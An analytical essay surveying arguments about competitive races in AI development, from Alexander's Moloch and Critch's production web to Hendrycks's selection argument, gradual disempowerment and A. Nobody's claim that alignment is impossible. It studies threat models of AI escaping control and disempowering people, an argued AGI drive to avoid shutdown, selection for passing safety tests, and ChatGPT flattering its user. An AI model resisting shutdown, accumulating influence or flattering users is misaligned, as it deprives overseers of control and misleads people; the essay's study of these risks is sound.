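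The fish farmers make a decision, but competition can also produce an outcome nobody chose without one. In another of Alexander's examples, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the island can feed no more, and from then on some of each generation die. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members. Suppose its members leave 5 percent more surviving descendants per generation than other rats do. If the sect starts as 1 percent of the population, it will be the majority after about 95 generations and exceed 99 percent after about 190, so art can vanish even if no rat wanted it to. Sects that limit their births or ration the island's food disappear in the same way.

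The fish farmers could escape at any time by making an agreement that someone enforces. The rats would need a rule binding every sect, and would have to make it while some of them still cared about art.

### What holds the traps back

Alexander gives several reasons why most people do not live at the edge of subsistence. When resources are plentiful, people can do things that bring no competitive advantage and still survive. Physical limits also help, because exhausted and hungry workers produce less, so an employer gains nothing from cruelty beyond a certain point. Markets and elections partly reward those who give people what they want. People can also coordinate through laws, customs, schools, guilds and other institutions that combine an agreement with a way to enforce it.

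Alexander expects technology to weaken all of the restraints on competition. Machines do not need sleep, and digital agents that can copy themselves could use up any surplus much faster than a human population could. A coffee plantation now has to pay wages that workers will accept and sell coffee that customers will drink. If robots pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs the workers, and if robots do every job more cheaply, people have no wages and hardly matter as customers either. Technology can make coordination easier by helping people communicate, but it can also create forms of trade that no government can trace. A superintelligence would have more power than everyone trying to coordinate against it. Alexander therefore puts his hope in a single "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that could end the competition.

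In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, José Luis Ricón replies that people escape such traps all the time. The fish farmers could sign a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 of them sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Each farmer then earns $700 by signing and nothing by refusing, because a single refusal collapses the deal. The fine only has to exceed the $299 a month that cheating would bring. Ricón recognises that one farmer might demand payment before signing. The others would earn nothing without a deal, so that farmer could in principle ask each of them for almost $700 and take nearly all of the lake's $700,000 profit. Ricón answers that a court would have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake.

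He also disputes the comparison between markets and evolution. People, unlike evolution, can anticipate a shortage and change their plans, and companies can learn from one another. Most people also care at least a little about others, which he thinks is enough to make many agreements work. He cites studies that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, though he accepts some evidence of one in labour regulation.

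In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same gap between theory and history. Strong enough pressure to maximise one thing should destroy everything else that people value, yet most of the world is better off than it has ever been. He suggests that those who despair are often imagining something close to perfect competition, where everyone must sacrifice whatever else they value to gain an advantage, but real competition is usually much looser.

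Historical population growth also raises doubts about the rat example. In the blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian explains that the world's population has grown more or less continuously since farming began and never reached a global ceiling. The long run in which the Malthusian trap closes is "so long that it almost doesn't matter". Rising populations did put pressure on particular regions, however, so the mechanism was real.

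These objections work well against the idea that competition soon destroys everything of value. They are less reassuring about advanced AI, because Alexander expects many of the protections they describe to disappear. For example, the companies in Ricón's argument have to please their workers only while they need workers. Ricón concedes that nobody yet knows how to solve the problems of superintelligence and a world of copied human minds, and argues that people are mostly safe until those arrive. The history of population gives some reason for hope, because new technology repeatedly created more room for people to live in. But human populations grow over generations, while a company can copy a program in minutes.

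### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines how an economy that runs on AI might fall into this kind of trap. Software companies start selling an assistant that can manage staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Companies that use it work and negotiate faster, so the others must adopt it or fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of the companies' human workers, who leave with generous payments.

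At first, almost everyone seems to gain. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anybody. The companies' directors grow less sure that the companies still serve people, but by the time everyone can see that they don't, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

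Critch tells several versions of the story to show how little the details matter. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues when a participant drops out and does not depend on who plays which role. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it does not matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains that we can learn more about such an outcome from the structure of a market, such as its monopolies, regulation and unions, than from the conduct of any one firm.

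If Critch is right, shutting down or reforming one company would achieve little, because another would take over its role. He thinks it would be valuable to make sure that all participants, human or artificial, have strong preferences against human extinction, and to reduce the competitive pressure itself. He adds that it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind.

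Keeping people involved in decisions may not be enough. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and a malfunction produces a false report of an attack. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other officials read the report and retaliate because those are their orders. Everyone dies in both versions. A person who has to follow the same rule as the machine, with no time to question it, adds little protection.

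In the production web, people could still change course at several points. Directors decide how much to delegate, and governments decide whether to relax their rules to attract business. It becomes too late once shutting down the companies would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them to survive. One reader who admired Critch's post objected that it makes the economy too efficient. Large companies can survive for years without adopting the best methods, and customers may rebel against a change they dislike. Such delays might not stop the process, but they would give people more time to notice it.

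### Whether aligned systems would prevent it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the production web could arise if each company's AI served its shareholders. A company can compete hard, reinvest most of its income and still pay its owners when they want the money. He asked when and why it would stop paying them. He argued that if food or oxygen were running short, systems that served people would work to secure supplies. Long before then, an aligned chief executive could explain the danger to the board, and aligned systems could help their owners negotiate agreements with other companies and countries.

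Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, argues that a few major powers could force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would warn those countries' leaders that they would die along with everyone else. He expects this warning to motivate them as fear of nuclear war does, and more strongly than concern about the climate. He accepts that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thinks they probably would not.

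Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might begin by consulting the board regularly. The directors would find that these meetings made the company slower than its competitors, and tell it to consult them less. It might warn them that its decisions would match their wishes less closely, and they might tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they might fail to agree, and antitrust law could hinder an agreement. Critch also pointed out that small imperfections compound, so a system that preserves 99.99 percent of what matters at each step preserves almost nothing after a million steps.

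Christiano considers a system plainly misaligned if it keeps its owners satisfied from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as misalignment. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it also matters how much work it takes to keep checking the system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system is nearly aligned, and the company skips the checks because of competition. If checking takes a large share of the effort that went into training, the problem looks more like an alignment failure.

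Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs too little for competition to rule it out. He estimated that if owners reinvest 99 percent of their income on average, an owner who reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people's welfare would lose about half of its share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is only about 31 percent. But the loss depends heavily on the gap in reinvestment rates, and an owner who reinvested only 50 percent would end up with about 1 percent of its original share.

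Critch agrees that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worries about the early period, when a group within one country might gain an edge by caring less about human control, and a rival country might then let a similar group take over to keep up. Each step could be too small to prompt the two governments to negotiate. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such a race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a takeover by a single power would do so. These are personal estimates, and neither man had data on how large the early advantage would be.

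Christiano has the stronger case about owners. Capable AI systems that really served a company's shareholders would probably warn them and keep them from suffocating. But many people own few shares or none, and a system that bargains well for its owner has no reason to bargain for anybody else. Governments could protect these people through taxes and laws if the public still had influence over those governments.

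### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can act on AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires variation between individuals, successors that resemble their predecessors, and traits that affect how many successors an individual leaves. It does not require genes. AI systems appear to meet these conditions. Developers produce many different models, build new ones with the code, data and methods of earlier ones, and abandon those that customers do not want.

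*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats much of this argument and describes the "selfish" traits that selection might favour. A trait is selfish in this sense if it expands the influence of AI systems to people's detriment, whether or not the system has any such aim. For example, an AI might help engineers build a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand. The engineers may have asked for that help, so the system can be both selfish and obedient. People lose control as a result, and they may be unable to recover it once AI systems are deeply embedded in society.

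A formula by the geneticist George Price, whose work Hendrycks cites, helps to make the argument precise. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next is

Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of all AI systems wait for human approval before acting and half do not, and companies make 10 percent more copies of those that do not wait because they work faster. If each system that waits leaves one successor, the covariance is 0.025 and w̄ is 1.05. The share of systems that act without approval then rises from 50 to about 52.4 percent in one generation, and it will keep rising as long as the advantage lasts.

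The formula also shows how people could stop the process without ending competition. If a law made unapproved action unprofitable, the covariance would fall to zero or below and the trait would stop spreading, although companies could still compete on price and quality. Owners and governments could also limit copying directly, because AI systems need computers, which people control for now.

Weak inheritance can also cancel a large advantage in reproduction. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, whose Christian members hope to outnumber everyone else by having many children. If they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while others had two, they would be more than half of it within three generations. But the movement's own supporters admit in an article that about 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only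 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink. An exact copy of a program inherits everything, but a developer can still remove a dangerous trait when it trains the next version.

The present development of AI resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to copy, and they mostly choose helpful ones. But breeders can only select for qualities they can detect. A developer that keeps whichever models pass its safety tests might select for safety, or for skill at passing tests. Competition also affects which systems developers choose. If customers pay more for systems that act without approval, a developer that refuses to sell such systems may lose business to one that sells them.

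People can intervene in this process whenever they decide whether to train, release, buy or retire a system. Hendrycks's argument becomes much stronger if AI systems take over those decisions, because the systems making them would then be subject to the same selection.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) considers what would happen to society if AI systems slowly replaced people in most of their roles. People influence economies, cultures and states partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The paper argues that this dependence has helped keep institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that it would weaken as AI became a cheaper or better substitute.

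Companies compete for customers and investment. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, and as more companies do so, wages make up a smaller part of total income. People then have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what people want. This can happen even if the AI systems do what their owners want.

Writers, broadcasters and online platforms compete for attention. If AI systems produce most stories, arguments and companionship, the ideas that spread will be those that suit the systems and the platforms that distribute their output. These ideas may please people in the short term but leave them worse off, or persuade them that their loss of influence does not matter. People would then be less able to judge the change and less motivated to resist it.

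States compete for security and wealth. Most of them need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that angers too many of these people puts itself in danger. A state that could tax automated companies and rely on AI for its administration and defence would have less to fear from its citizens. Countries that live mainly on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since some of their governments need little tax from the public and give it little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state comes to need its people less, at least if it still needs them for other things.

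Losses in one area can make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that grow rich through automation can pay for lobbying and shape public debate, while a public with less money and less reliable information will struggle more to get protective laws passed. Ricón suggests that the very rich owners of robots could support everyone else with a tiny fraction of their wealth, or that governments could pay a basic income. Either would solve the economic problem for as long as the payments continued. But people who live on such payments can't go on strike if the payments stop, so this solution depends on people keeping their political power.

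Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still avoid this outcome. They call for better measurement of human influence, international coordination, regulation, and limits on how quickly AI gains influence. Voters can most easily pass such measures while companies and governments still need voters. But it may be hard to persuade anyone to act then, since each new use of AI is likely to bring visible benefits and the loss of influence is difficult to see.

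*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part of the scenario into a flowchart. In the flowchart, more capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. Because no single system or event causes the harm, the paper places much of the remedy outside AI laboratories, in how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's basic needs. The flowchart makes the steps easier to examine, but they come from an existing scenario, so it is not independent evidence that they will happen.

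*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes a more critical view of the mechanisms described by Kulveit and colleagues and in a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and paying customers, which all depend on a fairly stable society. Mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in spending that halts progress while people still have enough power to change course. It could also lead frightened governments to automate their police and armies sooner, which would remove one of their main reasons to listen to their citizens.

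## Whether these accounts assume that someone can steer

Anyone who calls the race between AI developers a coordination failure is comparing it with something better that the developers could have had. A person who doubts that AI development can be steered may object that this comparison already takes steering for granted. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A coordination failure exists only if a better outcome is open to the parties.
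2. An outcome is open to them only if they have some means of reaching it.
3. The incentives that developers and states now face give them no such means.
4. Therefore, anyone who blames a coordination failure either assumes that someone could steer the parties to the better outcome or misdescribes their situation.

If this is right, people who think steering impossible should stop talking about coordination failures, and everyone else should explain who the steerer is.

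### What makes a better outcome open

The objection is persuasive partly because the words "open" and "means" can each be understood in several ways. An outcome can be physically possible for the parties to produce. For example, two developers could both leave their computers idle for a month. An outcome can also be enforceable by institutions, for example because inspectors could discover cheating and a court could punish it. Or it can already be in each party's interest, given what that party expects the others to do.

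A coordination failure requires only that the parties be physically able to reach a better outcome, not that each already has an incentive to help bring it about. Otherwise, a prisoner's dilemma would not count as a coordination failure, because neither prisoner has a reason to stay silent. The claim that an outcome is open to the parties only if they have a means of reaching it is therefore true if "means" includes any actions they could take, but false if it includes only incentives and institutions.

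In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses a test that fits this reading. He imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and would have needed another ten years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. To distinguish bad luck from coordination failure, Bostrom asks whether the key actors would still have gone ahead if they had coordinated adequately. That question has an answer even if the United States and Nazi Germany could not conceivably have made a deal, just as a doctor can say that a patient died for lack of a transplant without assuming that there was a donor.

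If coordination only has to be physically possible, though, nearly every costly war counts as a coordination failure, because the two armies could always have put down their weapons. A writer who recommends that developers coordinate needs the stronger claim that some institution could bring them to an agreement and keep them to it. The objection is fair against anyone who recommends coordination without defending that claim.

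Whether present incentives offer a way out depends on which game the parties are playing. Alexander describes a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule or fails to enforce one. Everybody hates the system but obeys it out of fear of everybody else. If each citizen believed the others would stop tomorrow, all would gladly stop and nobody would want to start again, so they need a believable signal but no ruler. A signal would not help the fish farmers on his polluted lake, because each of them gains by cheating even when the water is clean. In the earlier example, the two developers competing for a prize worth 10 are like the citizens when the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and like the fish farmers when it is 10 percent.

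Concern for other people is also an incentive. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Ricón suggests that Alexander seems to treat people as 100 percent selfish, and that assuming 95 percent selfishness would be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a developer in the example gives 95 percent of the weight to its own payoff and 5 percent to everyone else's, and the rest of the world would lose 200 in a catastrophe. This developer would want to rush against a careful rival only if the risk were below about 11 percent, compared with 17 percent for a wholly selfish developer, so a little altruism reduces the temptation to rush but does not remove it.

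### Alexander's Gardener

Alexander describes each trap both from a "god's-eye view", from which everyone could agree to stop, and from within the system, where nobody can stop first without great risk to themselves. He does not claim that anyone has the god's-eye view, so his description of the traps does not assume that someone can steer. He also says that people can change their incentives, much as they can dig canals to redirect water, but only when they have an incentive to do so.

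His remedy does require someone who can steer. He considers several limited candidates and finds them inadequate. Governments can keep companies out of traps, but politicians compete for votes and donations and fall into traps of their own. He takes the argument for a monarch seriously, since a monarch has supposedly won every competition and so has no incentives to obey. But real monarchs need generals and officials to keep them in power, so they have not escaped competition. A single well-run country could refuse to develop dangerous technology, but its neighbours might develop it anyway. The country would then have to develop it too, lose to them or spend more and more on its defences.

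Alexander concludes that only a Gardener ruling the whole universe would be safe from competition. He thinks a superintelligence could become one if it improved itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. He expects disaster if several systems do this at once.

The Gardener would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making body able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government or a dictatorship could also be a singleton, and the definition does not require a singleton to be kind. For the Gardener to exist, rapid self-improvement has to be possible, one project has to be far ahead of the rest, and that project has to know how to give its system human values. Alexander's hope depends on all three conditions, but his diagnosis would hold without them because the traps would be just as bad if nobody could ever build a Gardener.

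### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

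The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives; many pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

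If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the threat would come from the few people who want destruction, and governments would have to watch everyone to stop them. Other technologies are dangerous because they give powerful actors with ordinary motives a reason to put civilisation at risk. Bostrom puts his imagined version of the Manhattan Project in this group. A race between AI developers seems to belong there too, as long as only a few organisations can build the most dangerous systems. An effective agreement among those organisations would then remove much of the danger without anyone policing the public. If the same systems became cheap to build, they would be more like the easily made bomb.

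Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping all technological development would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

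Bostrom says a vulnerable world would need policing and global governance, but he does not assume that anyone can currently provide them. His hypothesis is a conditional claim about what happens if the world stays as it is, so it could be true even if no one had the power to change the world.

### Developers as their own steerers

Askell and colleagues look for steering among the developers themselves. They name five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety:

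- Companies trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rivals do not.
- A company gains little by defecting while its rivals cooperate.
- All of them lose a lot if everyone defects.

The payoffs in the two-developer example show how these conditions work. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, it does better to be careful itself when

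q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what a developer expects to gain by matching a careful rival, and the right side is what it expects to lose by being careful alone. Trust raises q, and the other four conditions concern the payoffs R, S, T and P. When the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a developer needs to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be careful. If some customers prefer a safer product, and this raises the payoff from being careful alone by 2, the threshold falls to 67 percent. Adding a fine of 1 for rushing alone lowers it to 50 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, no amount of trust is enough unless the payoffs change.

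Askell and colleagues suggest that companies and others correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of the work to oversight, and reward higher standards. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. The belief that nobody can steer AI development might similarly be self-fulfilling, because a developer who holds it has less reason to expect restraint from its rivals.

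In this account, existing companies, customers, regulators and courts do the steering. Some companies have also asked for outside help, as Microsoft did when it called for regulation that would make companies invest in measures to reduce the risks of facial recognition. But Askell and colleagues claim only that useful steps are possible, not that these steps would be enough to stop a race for a technology that promised its owner lasting power.

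Stefan Torges's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, examines a different failure, in which two AI systems each serve their developers faithfully but cannot reach a bargain, and a ruinous conflict results. Torges argues that high intelligence might not prevent this, because the systems could have different ideas of a fair deal, or one could mistake the other's threat for a bluff. They could try to agree on a standard of fairness first, but each standard would favour one side, so the same dispute would recur.

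He thinks that today's developers are better placed to solve the problem than more capable successors, largely because they know less. Suppose two developers are choosing between two technical standards. A developer gets 3 if both adopt the standard that favours it, 2 if both adopt the other one, and 0 if they choose differently. If each knows which standard favours it and they choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each picks its favourite 60 percent of the time, and they end up with incompatible systems 52 percent of the time. But if neither can tell which standard will favour it, each expects 2.5 from either standard if both adopt the same one, so they can choose by tossing a coin.

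Torges does not think success is assured. Developers may not notice the problem until it is too late. In his model, coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead and the other adapts to its choice, and in that case the leader might be able to dominate anyway. His optimism also applies only partly to the race itself. Once two developers have made their systems compatible, neither gains by breaking the agreement, but a developer that has agreed to slow down may gain a great deal by doing so.

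### Land's denial

The philosopher Nick Land comes closest to denying that anyone steers. As Alexander presents him, Land believes that people should conform to natural law, and that societies decline and fall if they defy it for too long, for example by supporting people who could not survive on their own. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, an essay about the desire for control, cites Land as an example of extreme allegiance to the machinery of technology and capitalism. Carlsmith does not claim to know Land's work deeply, and thinks one of Land's posts could also be read as plain nihilism.

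Advice to conform makes sense only if people could do something else, at least for a while. On this evidence, Land allows that people can choose but denies that steering can last. He also seems to welcome the result. If it is good that competition replaces people with machines, the parties have not missed a better outcome, so there is no coordination failure to explain.

Carlsmith separates the prediction that the strongest will win from the judgement that whatever wins is good. A person could accept the prediction, reject the judgement, and consider the outcome a disaster that everyone would have preferred to avoid. That person can consistently believe in a coordination failure without believing that anyone can steer.

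| Account | Who fails to coordinate | Who could steer | Does that steerer exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Companies, states and anyone else in close competition | A superintelligence with human values | No |
| Bostrom | Powerful actors whose incentives lead them to endanger everyone | Effective global governance, with much stronger policing against some dangers | States do, but not a reliable global body |
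| Askell and colleagues | AI companies | The companies, together with those who can change their incentives | Yes, but perhaps not with enough influence |
| Torges | Developers, and later their AI systems | Developers, before they know who would gain from which agreement | Yes, if they notice the problem in time |
| Land | Nobody, if the outcome is welcome | Nobody for long | No |

### Building a steerer during the race

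A steerer strong enough to end the race does not exist yet, so someone would have to build it or give it power while the race was going on. For Alexander's Gardener, this means that a company or government would have to win the race first. The prospect could make the race worse. In the two-developer example, with a prize worth V, a developer wants to rush against a careful rival whenever the chance of catastrophe is below

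V / (2(V + 20)).

The limit is 17 percent when the prize is worth 10. The prize is worth more if the winner also gets to decide the world's future. The limit rises to 33 percent when the prize is worth 40, and to 42 percent when it is worth 100. If developers all expected the Gardener to serve everyone equally, they would care less about who built it. But Carlsmith suggests that people who could acquire such power tend to trust their own values more than anybody else's.

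Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, hopes for a shorter intervention. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky thinks humanity can be saved only if someone performs a "pivotal act", using AI to prevent everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky gives the example of destroying all the GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, as a slight overestimate of the power required, and does not advocate doing it. Anyone attempting a pivotal act would need a system strong enough to do something comparable and safe enough to trust with it. They would need it before a rival had a dangerous system, so they would have to solve alignment under the same competitive pressure they hoped to remove.

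Governments or companies would have to agree to empower an international body, and each might prefer that only the others accept its limits. Founding an institution can still be easier than cooperating without one, even though it raises a similar problem. Like the contract for the fish farmers' lake, an agreement between the two developers could be written to take effect only if both sign, so neither risks anything by signing first. Each could deposit 5 with a bank, which would return the money unless that developer rushed. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat of losing the deposit would make care the better choice whatever the rival does.

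The bank has to find out who has rushed, and both developers have to trust it to keep the money, but it needs no army and no authority over anything else. Companies can usually rely on courts for this, but two great powers have no court above them, and neither would easily hand over a deposit large enough to matter. Alexander goes further and says coordination works only if the coordinators have at least 51 percent of the force.

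The regress is therefore a serious practical difficulty, but it does not prove that nobody can steer. If it did, it would also prove that governments, guilds and schools could never have begun, since their founders also had reasons to cheat one another. Rival states have also sometimes given up weapons together. But the people who made these arrangements usually had time to fail and try again. If the first decisive AI system is also the first real test of an agreement, developers may get only one attempt.

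Askell and colleagues also consider a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other indefinitely, and cite research suggesting that such races tend to produce monopolies. A company able to steer AI development could then emerge without anyone deciding to create one, though it would answer mainly to its owners.

### Whether the steerer would be worse than the trap

Alexander recognises that a perfectly coordinated world risks rule by someone like Stalin, but that a world without central authority stays caught in its traps, and he calls this a hard problem. Carlsmith observes that by the end of the essay Alexander has chosen the Gardener and seems willing to run a substantial risk of tyranny. Carlsmith has the same worry about the pivotal act, since anyone who could destroy all the world's GPUs could do many other things.

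Carlsmith also notices that people who want to take control of the universe for good ends resemble the AI systems they fear. Both seek power to get what they want, and they differ only in their goals. Dictators and planned economies have given people good reason to distrust anyone who says that good ends justify taking control, and many societies have developed checks and balances, individual rights and pluralism partly in response. Carlsmith still supports some control, including laws against making biological weapons at home and the regulation of nuclear weapons, and would accept similar rules for AI if the same reasons apply.

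The economist Robin Hanson raises a different concern, which applies even to a well-meaning steerer. In *Earth: A Status Report*, written after Agnes Callard asked him to comment on Alexander's essay, he argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for the decay of large systems. A world government could decay too, with no rival to replace it. Hanson adds that central rulers might be reluctant to let civilisation spread to distant places that would be harder to control. Nobody can test this directly, because the world has never had a single government. But the argument counts against a Gardener meant to rule forever, since a small defect would have unlimited time to grow.

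How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a steerer would reduce this to 5 percent, and permanent tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The steerer is then worth having if its chance of becoming tyrannical is below about 32 percent. If tyranny would be just as bad as the catastrophe, the limit is about 16 percent. If tyranny would be half as bad but the race has only an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, the limit is about 6 percent. Two people who agree about the steerer could therefore disagree about whether to create it, because one of them thinks the race is more dangerous.

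Bostrom similarly asks whether the default condition is dangerous enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. Much depends on whether it is necessary. In a vulnerable world, devastation is by definition extremely likely unless something drastic changes. But nobody knows whether the actual world is vulnerable, and a government that wanted more power would have an obvious reason to say that it was.

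The objection from tyranny is strongest against a steerer with general and permanent powers. Bostrom also describes narrower protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. A comparable body for AI might inspect the largest data centres and suspend dangerous training runs, with no army, no authority over other matters, and a mandate that expired unless its members renewed it. These limits would make it less able to become a tyrant, but also less able to stop a powerful state that was determined to cheat. It would be most likely to work while few organisations could build the most dangerous systems. If building them becomes cheap, the same protection would require watching far more people, so delay could leave only the kinds of steerer most likely to become tyrannical.

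## The argument that alignment is impossible under present incentives

Some writers doubt that anyone will steer AI development in time, because they think that competition makes alignment itself impossible. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Competition rewards capability and speed.
2. Alignment costs some of both.
3. Developers that refuse this cost overtake those that pay it.
4. One sufficiently capable misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe.
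5. No agreement binds every developer.

If all five are true and developers keep building more capable systems, one of those systems will eventually cause a catastrophe. This conclusion would still follow if some developers aligned their own systems perfectly, because a rival that had not would still endanger the world.

A critic has to weaken both premises, because each can partly substitute for the other. If one misaligned system is always enough to cause the catastrophe, a single careless developer can bring it about even while careful developers prosper. If careful developers always lose, every leading system will be misaligned, so the damage one system could do alone matters less.

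The premises about the cost of alignment and about agreements raise familiar doubts. Some alignment work makes a product more useful, and Roussel and colleagues think self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. But even if alignment is always costly and no agreement ever holds, the other three premises are too weak to show that catastrophe is certain.

### A. Nobody's version

The pseudonymous A. Nobody (2025) makes the most uncompromising version of this argument in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*. He argues that AGI will destroy humanity because of capitalism and rivalry between states, whatever anyone intends. In his view, if one company keeps its safety limits, another will remove them, and if governments ban AGI, some will develop it in secret. He expects AGI to protect itself because it cannot finish a task once it is switched off, and therefore to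 escape human control.

He wrote the essay with help from ChatGPT and included the chatbot's praise at the end. When he asked whether it had just been agreeing with him, it said it had looked for flaws and found very few. One reader replied that a language model tends to reinforce whatever scenario a user presents, so its approval shows that the argument is coherent, not that it is true.

He later turned the essay into the first chapter of a book, *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*. There he says that other writers think capitalism makes alignment harder, whereas he thinks it makes alignment "systemically and structurally impossible". He also makes weaker claims in the chapter, calling the loss of control "near-inevitable" and the chance of an aligned AGI "vanishingly small". The book was published under another pseudonym as *Driven to Extinction* (Axiom, 2025). In it he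 asks how anyone could force competing companies and states to use alignment even if researchers achieved it. That question is harder to answer than the claim of impossibility because it allows that the technical problem might be solvable.

According to the chapter, four earlier writers saw parts of the argument but still implicitly assume that people could align or steer AGI if they did enough. They are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about complex systems. ChatGPT produced this comparison in the original essay, describing Bostrom as treating AI as something people might steer if they acted quickly, and Schmachtenberger as relying on human wisdom.

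The charge is only partly fair. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if nobody could change that world. Yudkowsky does believe people can change course, but he says so openly. Nobody finds this hope dangerous, because a developer can always reply that its systems are already safe enough. That may be a reason to prefer an argument that leaves no room for hope, but it is not evidence that the argument is correct.

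He seems to believe that steering is possible but that nobody has enough reason to do it, which puts him closer to the writers he criticises than he suggests. He writes that research, policy and summits are misdirected "unless they also address the competitive incentives" behind misalignment. In reply to a reader, he also accepted that people could prevent the outcome if every party able to build AGI cooperated, though he thought this unlikely.

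### How readers replied

A. Nobody describes the response to his essay as muted, and attributes this to people's tendency to reject what conflicts with their view of the world. Several readers gave a simpler explanation, that they had heard the argument before. One cited a 2011 text on how an arms race might prevent the caution needed to avoid an AI disaster, and another pointed to Alexander's essay on Moloch. A. Nobody replied that these writers conclude only that the situation is dangerous, while he concludes that alignment is impossible under present incentives. The difference is real, but the step from danger to impossibility is also the part of his argument that most needs proof.

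Some readers thought it unhelpful to blame capitalism, since no one is about to abolish it. One noted that separate nations would race even without it, and A. Nobody agreed that the real subject was competition. When a commenter on the original essay suggested that society should have pursued a "wisdom explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion, A. Nobody doubted that competition would ever have allowed it. The commenter answered that it was hard to say because no one had tried.

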